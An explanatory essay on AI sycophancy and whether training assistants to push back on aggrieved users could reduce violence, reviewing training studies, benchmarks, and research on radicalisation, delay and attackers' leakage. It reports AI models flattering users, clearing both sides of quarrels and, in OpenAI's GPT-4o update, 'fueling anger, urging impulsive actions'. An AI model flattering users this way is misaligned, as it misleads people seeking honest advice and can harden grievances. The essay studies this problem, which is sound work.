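# Should AI assistants deliberately disagree with their users? Social friction, grievance and violence

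## Agreeable assistants and the worry about lost pushback

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for personal advice as well as facts. The assistants tend to side with whoever is asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views, actions or self-image more than is warranted. For most users, the harm is some bad advice. Some writers fear greater harm when a user feels wronged by other people and might, in rare cases, turn violent. They have proposed that developers train assistants to push back.

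On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a dispute, someone asked whether it was wrong to want payment for the "emotional labor" of looking after a sibling and the house for a week. One reader said it was, and told the poster to imagine how hard the same work must be on the parents. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same post to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, and it replied that feeling upset about not being compensated was understandable. A friend would have had more reason to be candid than the reader or the model. Cheng and colleagues point out that a friend who advises on a quarrel may think about everyone the advice affects, and has to go on living among those people.

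The reader's reply is a mild instance of social friction, the resistance a person meets from others, such as disagreement, refusal of help, delay, demands or the risk of being reported. "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people," Myra Cheng, who led the research, said in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The question is whether developers should restore some of that friction through deliberate disagreement, in the hope that fewer grievances will end in violence. Deliberate disagreement here means disagreement that developers train or instruct an assistant to supply beyond what its own assessment of the case would produce. If an assistant sided with the parents because it judged them to be right, that would be an honest answer rather than deliberate disagreement.

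### How training produces agreement

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate selected examples of good answers. Most developers then train it on preferences, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and uses those predictions to score answers. The developer then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

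The tendency to agree starts with the people who compare assistants' answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of these comparisons, labelled each pair on 23 features, and estimated which features predicted the answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. They may favour agreement because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake.

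The reward model learns this preference. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states a common misconception. It scored a well-written endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a proper explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower in 45% of cases.

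What happens in the last step can be written down. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for an assistant that a developer has trained to the optimum against a fixed reward model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

β stands for how hard the developer optimises. Optimisation multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. Agreement with a false claim therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have, on average, a larger factor than the others. Suppose an assistant agrees with some false claim half the time, and each agreeing answer scores one point above each correcting one. With β at 1, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to about 2.7, so the assistant agrees 73% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 88% of the time. A slight preference among the raters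 can thus become a strong tendency in the assistant. An assistant that almost never agreed with the claim initially would hardly change.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then picked the top-scoring reply out of many drafts, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Selecting for high scores can therefore make an assistant more agreeable, but on most of these prompts it made correction more likely.

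Sycophancy also seems to begin before models are trained on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning started. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models, on three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge, however, that larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data and had been through preference training themselves. Human ratings may therefore have influenced the small models indirectly.

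*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results. It distinguishes deference to a claim in the prompt from capitulation, where the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. Among the 13 versions of open models tested, every one that had only been pre-trained showed deference, but capitulation was largely absent in those versions. Every version with later training showed capitulation. The questions were multiple-choice with a right answer, so the findings may not extend to family quarrels. If they do, capitulation seems more worrying than deference when the user is aggrieved, because such a user is likely to argue back.

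OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the effects. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it and no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

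### How often assistants affirm

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the best-known measurement in *Science* in March 2026, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Their measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of answers that explicitly approve of what the user did or plans to do, out of all answers that either explicitly approve or explicitly decline to approve.

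The 49% is a difference in percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the paper's chart as showing models between 38 and 55 points above a human rate of 39% on ordinary advice questions, which puts the average model at about 87%. The count excludes answers that took no side, and for the median model the advice figure is based on 885 of 3,027 questions. The result means that assistants usually sided with the user when they took a side, not that they approved of nearly everything people told them.

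*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark from many of the same researchers, defines sycophancy more broadly, as anything that protects the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. This includes comforting words, vague advice and leaving a doubtful premise unchallenged.

| Study | What counted as affirmation | Prompts | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
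| Cheng and colleagues, *Science* | Explicit approval of the user's action | 3,027 advice questions | about 87% | 39% |
| | The same | 2,000 Reddit posts whose author readers had judged at fault | 51% | 0% |
| | The same | 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 47% | no comparison |
| Cheng and colleagues, *ELEPHANT* | Validating the user's feelings | The advice questions | 72% | 22% |
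| | Avoiding direct guidance | The advice questions | 84% | 21% |
| | Accepting the user's framing | The advice questions | 88% | 60% |
| | Clearing the user of blame on both sides of one quarrel | 1,591 pairs of accounts | 48% | no comparison |

Some of these comparisons are stronger evidence than others. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had condemned. The human answers to the advice questions came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the *Science* paper. Neither group is known for comforting people, so part of the gap in emotional validation may reflect a difference in manners, and kindness to someone in distress is often warranted. The researchers present the human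 rates as a description of prevailing American norms and do not claim that assistants should match them.

The paired accounts are stronger evidence. For each pair, the researchers took a post whose author the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o retell the story from the other party's side. A judge with any consistent standard would clear at most one party. The models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of pairs, and differences in politeness or moral outlook cannot explain that. Some doubt remains, because a retelling in the wrongdoer's voice may make the conduct look better than it was. The rate varied widely by model, from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as less sycophantic, cleared both sides in 22% of pairs, against 40% for GPT-4o. But when users stated an unsupported assumption, such as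 that a partner did not care about them, GPT-5 left it unchallenged about 95% of the time, the highest rate of the 11 models.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026), the broadest later measurement, plots models by release date and compares how many considerations they offer for and against what the user favours. Every model offered more in favour. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, and from 2024 on there was no significant trend in either direction. By that measure, developers' efforts had not reduced sycophancy across the field.

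### Holding a grievance and acting on it

A grievance is a person's conviction that someone has wronged them and is to blame for it. The poster who wanted to be paid for a week of care had a minor one. Others last for years and involve an employer, a former partner, a court or a whole group of people. A grievance can be justified, but an assistant usually hears only one side of it, and the *Science* study's experiments on users suggest that affirmation makes people more certain they were right.

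A user whose views an assistant affirms is not necessarily dangerous. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study political violence, separate a pyramid of opinion from a pyramid of action. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about a cause. Above them are those who sympathise with it, then those who think violence on its behalf is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. Most people with extreme opinions are at the bottom of the action pyramid. In *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a plan for a review of research on families and extremism, Zych and Nasaescu (2021) note that usually only a small number of radicalised people behave violently, and that radical beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for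 becoming a terrorist. They add that researchers usually assume radical thinking comes first in those who do become violent. Efforts to change opinions might therefore still prevent some attacks, though indirectly.

McCauley and Moskalenko were writing about political causes. Private grudges have no movement behind them, but the gap between feeling and action seems at least as wide for them, since few of the many people who have hated a manager have attacked one.

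Changing a view and preventing an act are therefore different aims, and it is possible to achieve either without the other. Suppose 10,000 users have a bitter grievance and two of them will go on to attack someone. An assistant that softened the views of 3,000 of these users would do very well in a survey of attitudes, but it might not influence either attacker. Conversely, a man who refuses to lend his brother a car one evening may prevent an attack without changing the brother's grievance.

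## What other people do when they resist a grievance

The man who refuses to lend his brother a car and the Reddit reader who sides with the parents both create social friction, but only the reader disputes an opinion. A model trained to disagree would imitate only the reader, so anyone who wants assistants to restore lost friction needs to say which kind they want back.

### Perry's argument

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a two-page commentary that *Science* published alongside Cheng and colleagues' study. She argues that when people take a quarrel to someone they know, they sometimes get an unwelcome answer, and learn from the discomfort how their conduct looks to others. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups,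 and that may be affecting your relationships*. A flattering assistant gives distorted feedback, and users are hardly aware of the danger because the flattery is pleasant. Perry expects people who get a lot of such feedback to become worse at handling real social life.

In that article, Katherine Atwell, who studies sycophancy at Northeastern University, described another way people lose social friction, by "just defaulting to these models rather than talking to people". A franker assistant could restore some of the friction users miss because an assistant flatters them, but if they have stopped talking to their friends, it would replace only the part that consists of words.

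Perry's remarks concern ordinary social skill, not violence. Extending them to violence requires two more claims, that people who get less feedback hold their grievances more firmly, and that this leads some of them to attack someone when they otherwise would not have. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give the first claim some support, but the second is much harder to show.

*AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) makes a similar but more precise argument about learning. It attributes the problem to feedback that is not contingent, meaning that it stays much the same whatever the user says or does, rather than to AI being "too nice". For example, suppose a blunt friend takes a person's side in 80% of the quarrels where that person is right and 20% of those where the person is wrong. The friend's approval then multiplies the odds that the person is right by four. If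 an assistant approves in 90% and 80% of the same cases, its approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

If developers retrained the assistant to object in 90% of the cases where the user is wrong and 80% of those where the user is right, an objection would raise the odds that the user is wrong by the same factor of 1.1. The objection itself would be almost no evidence that the user is wrong, although the user might still learn something from the reasons given. Perry's argument therefore supports warranted disagreement, which depends on the case, better than it supports disagreement that developers add regardless of the case.

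### Six kinds of resistance

A warehouse worker who has lost his job might believe that his supervisor framed him for theft. The people around him can resist this grievance in at least six ways.

| What someone does | Definition | In the worker's case | Does it involve disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the story | Disputes that a wrong took place, who is to blame for it, or what it justifies | His sister says the stock records really did point to him | Yes |
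| Refuses to help | Withholds something the person needs in order to act | A friend will not drive him to the supervisor's house | Often about the plan; not necessarily about the grievance |
| Causes delay | Makes time pass between the urge to act and the chance to act | A cousin gets him to stay the night | No |
| Gives him something to lose | Maintains ties and commitments that an attack would destroy | His daughter's football team relies on him as its coach | No |
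| Pays caring attention | Notices that he is suffering and stays in touch | A neighbour eats with him every Sunday | No |
| Notices and reports | Recognises signs of danger and tells someone who can intervene | A former colleague tells the police about a threat | About the danger; not necessarily about the grievance |

Only the sister has to dispute his account. The friend with the car may be certain that the supervisor framed him and refuse to help only for fear of going to prison as an accomplice. The colleague who goes to the police may also think the sacking was a disgrace.

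Someone who contradicts an aggrieved person can dispute any of several claims. They can grant that the worker was innocent and that the supervisor is to blame, and still tell the worker that he has no right to hurt anyone. An assistant trained simply to disagree might well start by disputing the facts of the sacking, which the user knows far better than it does, when the claim most worth contesting is that he has a right to hurt someone.

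Designers of online services often use "friction" to mean only delay. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for design choices that deliberately slow down what users do on social media. Delay works directly only if the urge to act fades with time. It will do less against someone who has been planning for months, though it gives other people longer to notice.

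The idea that people behave well because they have something to lose has a long history in criminology. In *Causes of Delinquency* (1969), the American sociologist Travis Hirschi asked why most people obey the law, while other theorists had asked why some break it. His answer, social bond theory, was that people are held back by four kinds of ties to society. Attachment is caring what particular people think. Commitment is what someone has invested in schooling, work or a reputation and would risk by offending. Involvement is the time taken up by ordinary activities, and belief is the conviction that the rules deserve obedience. Only belief is an opinion, and because it is about rules, a person can hold it along with a bitter grievance.

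Hirschi tested the theory on secondary-school students in California, who reported their own thefts, vandalism and fights, which are very different from a planned attack on a supervisor. Still, the theory suggests that one event may both create a grievance and remove a restraint, which a list of separate functions can hide. Losing his job gave the worker someone to blame, and it also took away the wage and good name that he would have risked by attacking.

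One reason to count caring attention as resistance is the "quest for significance" theory of the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues. *Grassroots community actors leading the way* (Puigvert, Aiello and colleagues, 2020), a study of local efforts to prevent radicalisation, summarises the theory's three drivers of violent extremism: a need to matter, a narrative that justifies violence as a way of mattering, and a network of people who accept the narrative. Contradiction addresses the narrative, while the neighbour who cooks on Sundays can address the need to matter by giving attention, without offering any opinion about the supervisor.

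Someone who pays attention is also more likely to notice danger, but they may not report it. Puigvert and colleagues note that people close to a potential offender often hesitate to report, partly because they fear the consequences and partly because it could damage the relationship. The people who have the most to report may therefore also have the most to lose by doing so.

### Where the kinds come apart

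A friend might think the worker is right about everything and ring him every evening. That agreement can make the worker surer that he is right. But the friend also gives him company and a relationship he would lose by attacking, and would probably be among the first to hear if the worker started talking about a gun. Someone who counted only disagreement would miss these benefits and class the friend with a sycophantic assistant. Whether the benefits outweigh the effect of the agreement depends on what the friend does on hearing such talk. An assistant that agreed just as warmly would not provide all of these benefits merely by agreeing.

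A stranger online, by contrast, might read the worker's post, tell him that he was obviously stealing and move on. The stranger contradicts the story but performs none of the other functions. The comment may still help if it contains a fact the worker had not considered. But he may also take it as another rejection, and an experiment described below suggests that rejection can itself do harm.

Close friends do not always restrain one another. The forensic psychiatrist Marc Sageman, whose work Puigvert and colleagues summarise, found that people tend to join terrorist groups through existing friendships, often from childhood, and that they decide together. This is known as the "bunch of guys" theory. Such groups have plenty of what the table lists as resistance, because members pay attention to each other and each could lose the others' respect. But in a group that favours violence, a member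 may lose that respect by holding back. Hirschi thought that attachment to friends restrains people even if the friends are delinquents, which is hard to reconcile with Sageman's account.

Other research that Puigvert and colleagues review also suggests that the effect of social ties depends on who they are with. Friendships outside one's own group seem to protect against joining radical groups, while people with more uniform networks tend to have more radical beliefs. In a United Nations study, about a third of those surveyed said a friend or relative had pushed them to leave for Syria. These findings are mostly correlations, and people with radical beliefs also choose like-minded friends, so the findings do not show how much the friends changed anyone.

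Separating people from such a group does not always weaken their attachment to it either. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, describes a study of inmates in 35 Spanish prisons who had served an average of 56 months. Members of violent gangs came to identify less with their group during that time, but convicted jihadists, whom the prisons had also separated, did not. We therefore cannot predict the effect of giving a person something to lose, or of taking away bad company, without knowing the people and the cause.

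### Peers who are less willing to fight

Few experiments on friction have involved people who say they would use violence. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, ran one in Barcelona after nearly two years of fieldwork among Pakistani immigrants. From 146 men they selected those who agreed with jihadism, approved of violence against civilians and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. Thirty of the 45 who qualified took part. All supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group that carried out the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

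The researchers first worked out which values each man held sacred, meaning that no material reward would persuade him to give them up. The values they asked about ranged from India's rights over Kashmir to caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad. Inside a brain scanner, each man then rated how willing he was to fight and die for six sacred values and six others, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others. Next he saw his own ratings beside averages that the researchers had invented but presented as the opinion of Barcelona's Pakistani community. Some matched the man's rating and others were two points below it.

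After the scan, the men rated the values again. Where the invented community had been less willing to fight for a value, the men lowered their own willingness towards the community's level (p = 0.008), and they showed no sign of resisting this more for sacred values than for others. They felt more moral outrage when the community's low rating concerned a sacred value, but the change in their willingness did not depend on the outrage.

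The men in this experiment learned only that people like them would do less for their cause, and nobody told them the cause was wrong. Hamid and colleagues relate this to research on former extremists, who rarely change their beliefs (deradicalisation) but more often lose the motivation to defend them (disengagement). Six months later the researchers reached 18 of the men, whose sacred values had hardly changed. If the finding holds up, it is a reason to dispute what a grievance justifies rather than the grievance itself.

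This is still several steps from a real attack. The men only stated a willingness to fight and did not act on it. They gave the second rating in the same session as the first, and the six-month follow-up did not ask for it again. The comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers could not show an average two points below a rating of 1 or 2. The low averages therefore went to values with higher starting scores, and high scores tend to fall a little when people answer twice. This may explain part of the fall for non-sacred values, though it matters less for sacred ones, nearly all of which started near the top. An assistant could honestly copy the method only if it had true information that a user's peers were less willing to fight.

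### Rejection

Many of the same researchers found that friction can also have the opposite effect. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) started from a survey of 535 young men of Moroccan origin in the province of Barcelona. Half of them (267) said they were willing to defend values that jihadist groups promote, by means ranging from violent protest or funding militants to fighting and dying. Thirty-eight of these men, with an average age of 19, agreed to take part in an experiment.

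Each man rated his willingness to fight and die for sacred and non-sacred values, then played Cyberball, an online game of catch, with three players who had Spanish names and faces. He believed they were real people, but a program controlled them. It sent the ball to 19 of the men only twice in 30 throws, and to the other 19 a third of the time. After the game, which lasted about two minutes, the men rated their willingness again.

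The men excluded in the game became more willing to fight and die for their non-sacred values, relative to their sacred values and to the men in the other group (p = 0.019). Their willingness to do so for sacred values did not change in the same way, though it had started at about 4.7 out of 7 and so had room to rise. The researchers suggest that exclusion makes ordinary values more like sacred ones, but their most direct test of this idea found no clear difference. Excluded men afterwards treated an average of 1.5 of the six non-sacred values as sacred, against 1.3 for the others. Only 27 men had answered those questions.

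The men in the game faced rejection but no argument, and on this measure the rejection did harm. That makes it risky to assume that more friction is always better. The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when someone disputes a person's view and keeps talking to them, which is closer to what supporters of a challenging assistant have in mind.

The two Barcelona studies do not establish that restraint works when it comes from one's own community and backfires when it comes from outsiders. One study presented men with opinions and the other excluded them, and neither varied who the source was. Both also had small samples and measured what the men said in a laboratory. Pretus and colleagues think their result could well extend to active militants, because in their earlier work with frontline fighters both stated and actual willingness to fight were associated with sacred values.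 The exclusion lasted two minutes and was much milder than losing a job or a family, so the experiment could understate the effect of rejection in ordinary life as easily as overstate it.

### Slowing down

The evidence on delay covers what people did as well as what they said. *Thinking, Fast And Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports three large randomised trials in Chicago of programmes designed to change how disadvantaged young people make decisions. Two of the trials, in 2009–10 and 2013–15, tested Becoming a Man, a programme of group sessions for teenage boys from the non-profit Youth Guidance. In one exercise, a boy has thirty seconds to get a ball out of a partner's fist. Most boys try force, and hardly any think of asking for the ball. The group leader then gets them to talk about why.

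The theory behind the programme is that people respond to familiar situations automatically. Hitting back may be a sensible habit on a dangerous street but a disastrous one at school. The decisions at issue include how to respond to confrontations that could turn into serious violence, according to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The sessions are meant to make boys pause long enough to notice which situation they are in.

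Heller and colleagues found that participation cut total arrests by 28–35% and arrests for violent crime by 45–50% during the programme. In the first trial, it also raised graduation rates by 12–19%. Because the researchers assigned boys to the programme at random, these results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between boys who chose to join and boys who did not.

It is less certain that slowing down produced these results. Heller and colleagues say that their data on mechanisms "are not ideal". They found no positive evidence for the main alternatives they considered, which were better social skills or emotional intelligence, more self-control or "grit", and the general benefit of having a mentor. But they report only "suggestive support" for slowing down. Slowing down, as they describe it, also includes asking whether one could see the situation differently,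 so the boy is to some extent challenging his own view.

The trials also differ from the kind of delay in the table. The programme taught boys a habit they could use in any argument, while a cousin who persuades the worker to stay the night creates only one pause, and the worker may be just as angry in the morning. Boys who get into fights on the spur of the moment also have the most to gain from a pause, whereas attackers with a long-standing grievance have usually planned what they do. The trials make delay a plausible way to prevent violence in general, but they do not show that it stops such attackers.

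### Letting anger out

A sympathetic listener might encourage the worker to vent, believing that anger needs an outlet. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 research reports with 10,189 participants to test whether venting works. It grouped activities by their effect on arousal, the bodily state of readiness that includes a faster heartbeat and tense muscles. Meditation, relaxation and slow yoga lower arousal, while hitting a bag, screaming into a pillow and running raise it.

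Activities that lower arousal reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.82). Activities that raise arousal made almost no difference, with an average reduction of 0.02 and an interval from a reduction of 0.13 to an increase of 0.09. ScienceAlert, a science news site, reports that jogging was the most likely to increase anger, while ball games and other kinds of play seemed to lower arousal. It also quotes Bushman as saying that "any good feeling we get from venting actually reinforces aggression". His claim goes further than the pooled result, which shows that venting is useless on average but not harmful.

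The review has two limits that matter for someone like the worker. First, most participants were not angry when the experiment began. In the 18 measurements from people whom researchers had first provoked, for instance by insulting their essays, calming activities reduced anger and aggression by only 0.22, and the interval just reached zero. Someone who has nursed a grievance for months is probably more like these participants than like the others. Second, the studies measured mild outcomes. Researchers mostly used questionnaires, and a common laboratory measure of aggression was how loud a blast of noise people gave to an opponent who did not exist.

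The venting in these studies was also largely physical. Typing out a complaint to a friend or an assistant is different and may leave a person calmer or more worked up, depending on the reply. The review gives a reason to doubt that venting is good in itself. It does not show that listening is bad or that a listener has to disagree, since none of the calming activities required anyone to judge whether the anger was justified.

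## Evidence from people who attacked and people who did not

People who go on to attack others have usually told someone about their grievance or their views. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks on their own. In 79% of cases, other people knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family and friends knew of a specific intention to engage in terrorism, and in 58% someone knew details of the preparations. Many of the 119 were socially isolated, but they also regularly dealt with a wider movement or pressure group.

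Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a person of concern is moving towards violence and intervene, call such disclosures leakage. Estimates of how common it is vary considerably. RUSI (2016), a British defence and security think tank, found leakage by 46% of the European lone-actor terrorists it studied, even though it counted signs of extreme views as well as signs of an intention to act. Religiously inspired and right-wing attackers leaked about equally often, but 45% of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers was to friends or family, compared with only 18% of the leakage by right-wing attackers. The families of right-wing attackers may therefore have had fewer chances to respond.

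People around attackers know about their plans less often than about their views. A 2019 FBI report covered 52 lone attackers who struck in the United States between 1972 and 2015. In a quarter of the cases, at least one person knew of the planning or preparation, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. Federal findings on school attacks, reproduced by the safety company Navigate360, are similar to those of Gill and colleagues in that other people knew of the attacker's idea or plan beforehand, though most attackers had not directly threatened their targets.

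Friends and relatives therefore often have an opportunity to resist. It is harder to find out whether they did, and whether it made any difference.

### What the people around them did

The most detailed account is the FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), based on police files on 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The researchers left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. They could identify a grievance in 79% of the cases. Most often the shooter resented how a particular person had treated them (33%) or something an employer had done (16%). Ideology or hatred of a group was the main grievance in fewer than 7%.

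None of the 63 was completely cut off. Each lived with someone or had significant contact with other people, in person or online. In every case at least one person noticed something worrying, and Silver and colleagues counted what those people did about it:

- In 83% of cases, someone spoke to the shooter directly.
- In 54%, someone did nothing.
- In 51%, someone told an authority other than the police.
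- In 49%, someone discussed it with a friend or relative.
- In 41%, someone told the police.

The shares add up to more than 100% because several people usually noticed several things about the same shooter, and they responded differently.

The first figure covers much more than disagreement, so it does not show that most shooters met with disagreement and attacked anyway. A wife who asks her husband why he has stopped eating would count as having spoken to him directly, and so would a brother who tells him he is wrong about his boss. The worrying behaviours included changes in weight, poor sleep and drinking, as well as anger and threats. Silver and colleagues did not record how many of the conversations were arguments, or whether anyone disputed the grievance.

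Thirty-five of the shooters (56%) had leaked an intention to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18. Silver and colleagues found no case in which a bystander reported the leakage to the police, so the reports that did reach the police concerned other behaviour. Twenty-two shooters had threatened or confronted a target beforehand, but someone told the police about the threats in only four of those cases. Partners, relatives, friends and classmates were best placed to notice, and Silver and colleagues suggest that loyalty, disbelief and fear of the consequences may have kept them from reporting.

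Studies of terrorists had similar findings. According to UPI (2019), the FBI's 2019 report found that in most cases family, acquaintances or online contacts had been in a position to notice troubling behaviour, and that more than half of them made "some effort to intervene or voice their concerns". Seldon's *Top 5 Tips From the FBI* summarises a later document from the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, which drew on 150 court cases of Sunni violent extremists. A bystander noticed warning signs in 75% of the cases, and in more than half of those the bystanders took no action. Strangers noticed least often, but they were the most likely to report what they saw.

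Some attackers met nearly every kind of resistance. On 25 October 2023, a man in Lewiston, Maine, killed 18 people and injured 13 before killing himself. His teenage son, his brother, his co-workers and others had noticed his paranoia, worsening mental health and threats of violence. According to CREST's *Bystander reporting helps prevent mass violence*, a commentary for security professionals, people tried several times to raise their concerns with him, and bystanders reported him to the police at least twice. CREST blames the authorities for not recognising how important the reports were. It adds that people hesitate to report partly because they expect the authorities to be unreceptive or unhelpful.

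People who step in are often unsure that they helped. Rutgers School of Social Work's *Young People Often Try to Help in Gun-Related Crises* describes a survey of 2,653 young people who knew of a gun-related incident and had tried to help. About 10% thought they had helped a lot, and 43% thought they had not helped at all. The incidents ranged from hearing threats to suicides, so the survey is only loosely about planned attacks. People who intervene also usually can't know what would have happened otherwise, so someone who talks a friend out of an attack may conclude that the friend was never serious.

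### Why attackers alone cannot show protection

Resistance did not stop the attackers in these studies, by definition, and the studies leave out the people it did stop, so we can't tell from them whether resistance helps.

Researchers need to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack to learn whether challenging a person's grievances is associated with violence. Suppose they study 100 attackers and find that someone had challenged the grievances of 20 of them. This doesn't show that the other 80 attacked because nobody pushed back. Suppose the researchers also study 100 comparable people who had similar grievances but never attacked anyone. If someone had challenged 20 of them too, being challenged is not associated with attacking.

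If someone had instead challenged 60 of the non-attackers, having been challenged would be strongly associated with not attacking. The odds of having been challenged would still be 20 to 80, or 0.25, among attackers, but 60 to 40, or 1.5, among non-attackers. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.17, where 1 would mean no association. If someone had challenged only 10 of the non-attackers, the same figures for attackers would give an odds ratio of 2.25, and people who had been challenged would seem more dangerous than the rest.

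The FBI's figure of 83% has the same problem, since nobody knows how often people speak directly to worrying acquaintances who never shoot anyone. Silver and colleagues call their work "purely descriptive" and warn readers not to use the behaviours they list to predict violence.

Even a comparison group would not show whether being challenged makes people less likely to attack. People may argue with a friend who seems likely to listen and keep quiet around one who frightens them, so challenge would look protective even if it did nothing. Silver and colleagues found that 62% of the shooters had a history of abusive, harassing or oppressive behaviour, which would have given many people a good reason to keep quiet. Challenge could also look harmful if people speak up only when a friend starts to talk about guns, because those challenged most would already be the most dangerous.

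*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public, aged 18 to 50 and recruited through an online panel, who were asked about the same experiences. The public more often reported that someone important had ignored them, that someone had disrespected them or broken a promise, and that they had felt like a helpless victim. They also had more money problems and more troubled relationships. On average, they reported 5.3 of the stressful experiences that the researchers felt able to ask about openly, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists. A researcher who had looked only at terrorists might have listed several of these experiences as warning signs.

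Other differences were as expected. The terrorists were more likely to have recently lost a job, to have experienced prejudice or injustice, and to have shown escalating anger, and they were less likely to have children. However, the two sets of figures are not fully comparable. The public answered for themselves, while researchers coded the terrorists' lives from available information, which may not mention something like a broken promise. The true gap in everyday troubles is therefore probably smaller than the measured one, and could even be reversed.

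The survey also shows that some kinds of resistance are common. Among the public, 89% said that their family disapproved of violence and 85% said the same of their community. If a study found that most attackers came from disapproving families, we could not tell from that alone whether disapproval prevents violence. About 8% of the public had witnessed someone make a direct threat of extremist violence. Attacks are so rare that nearly all such threats must never be carried out, which helps to explain why people who hear one hesitate to call the police.

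### Leakage, reporting and the choice of comparison

The answer also depends on which non-attackers researchers choose. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compares 149 averted attacks with 80 completed ones. Leakage preceded about 60% of the averted attacks (89 of 149) and 24% of the completed ones (19 of 80), an odds ratio of about 4.8. The paper reports 82.4% and 17.6%, but these are the two groups' shares of all cases with leakage, and the counts above reproduce its test statistic. Averted attacks were also more likely to involve an accomplice (19.0% against 3.8%).

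The obvious explanation is that other people can stop a plot only if they hear of it, and an accomplice is one more person who might talk. This association is the best evidence so far that noticing and reporting prevent attacks, but part of it comes from how averted plots become known. Researchers can count an averted plot only if someone discovered it, and leakage is one of the main ways that happens. A student who plans an attack in secret and then gives up appears in neither group.

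A different comparison seems to give the opposite result. Threat assessors use a list of 18 warning signs called the TRAP-18, and *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* reviews research on how well it works. In one of the studies, Challacombe and Lucas compared 58 American "sovereign citizens", who belong to an anti-government movement. Thirty had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 had committed only non-violent crimes. Leakage, personal grievance coupled with moral outrage, and frustrated career ambitions were all more common among the violent ones.

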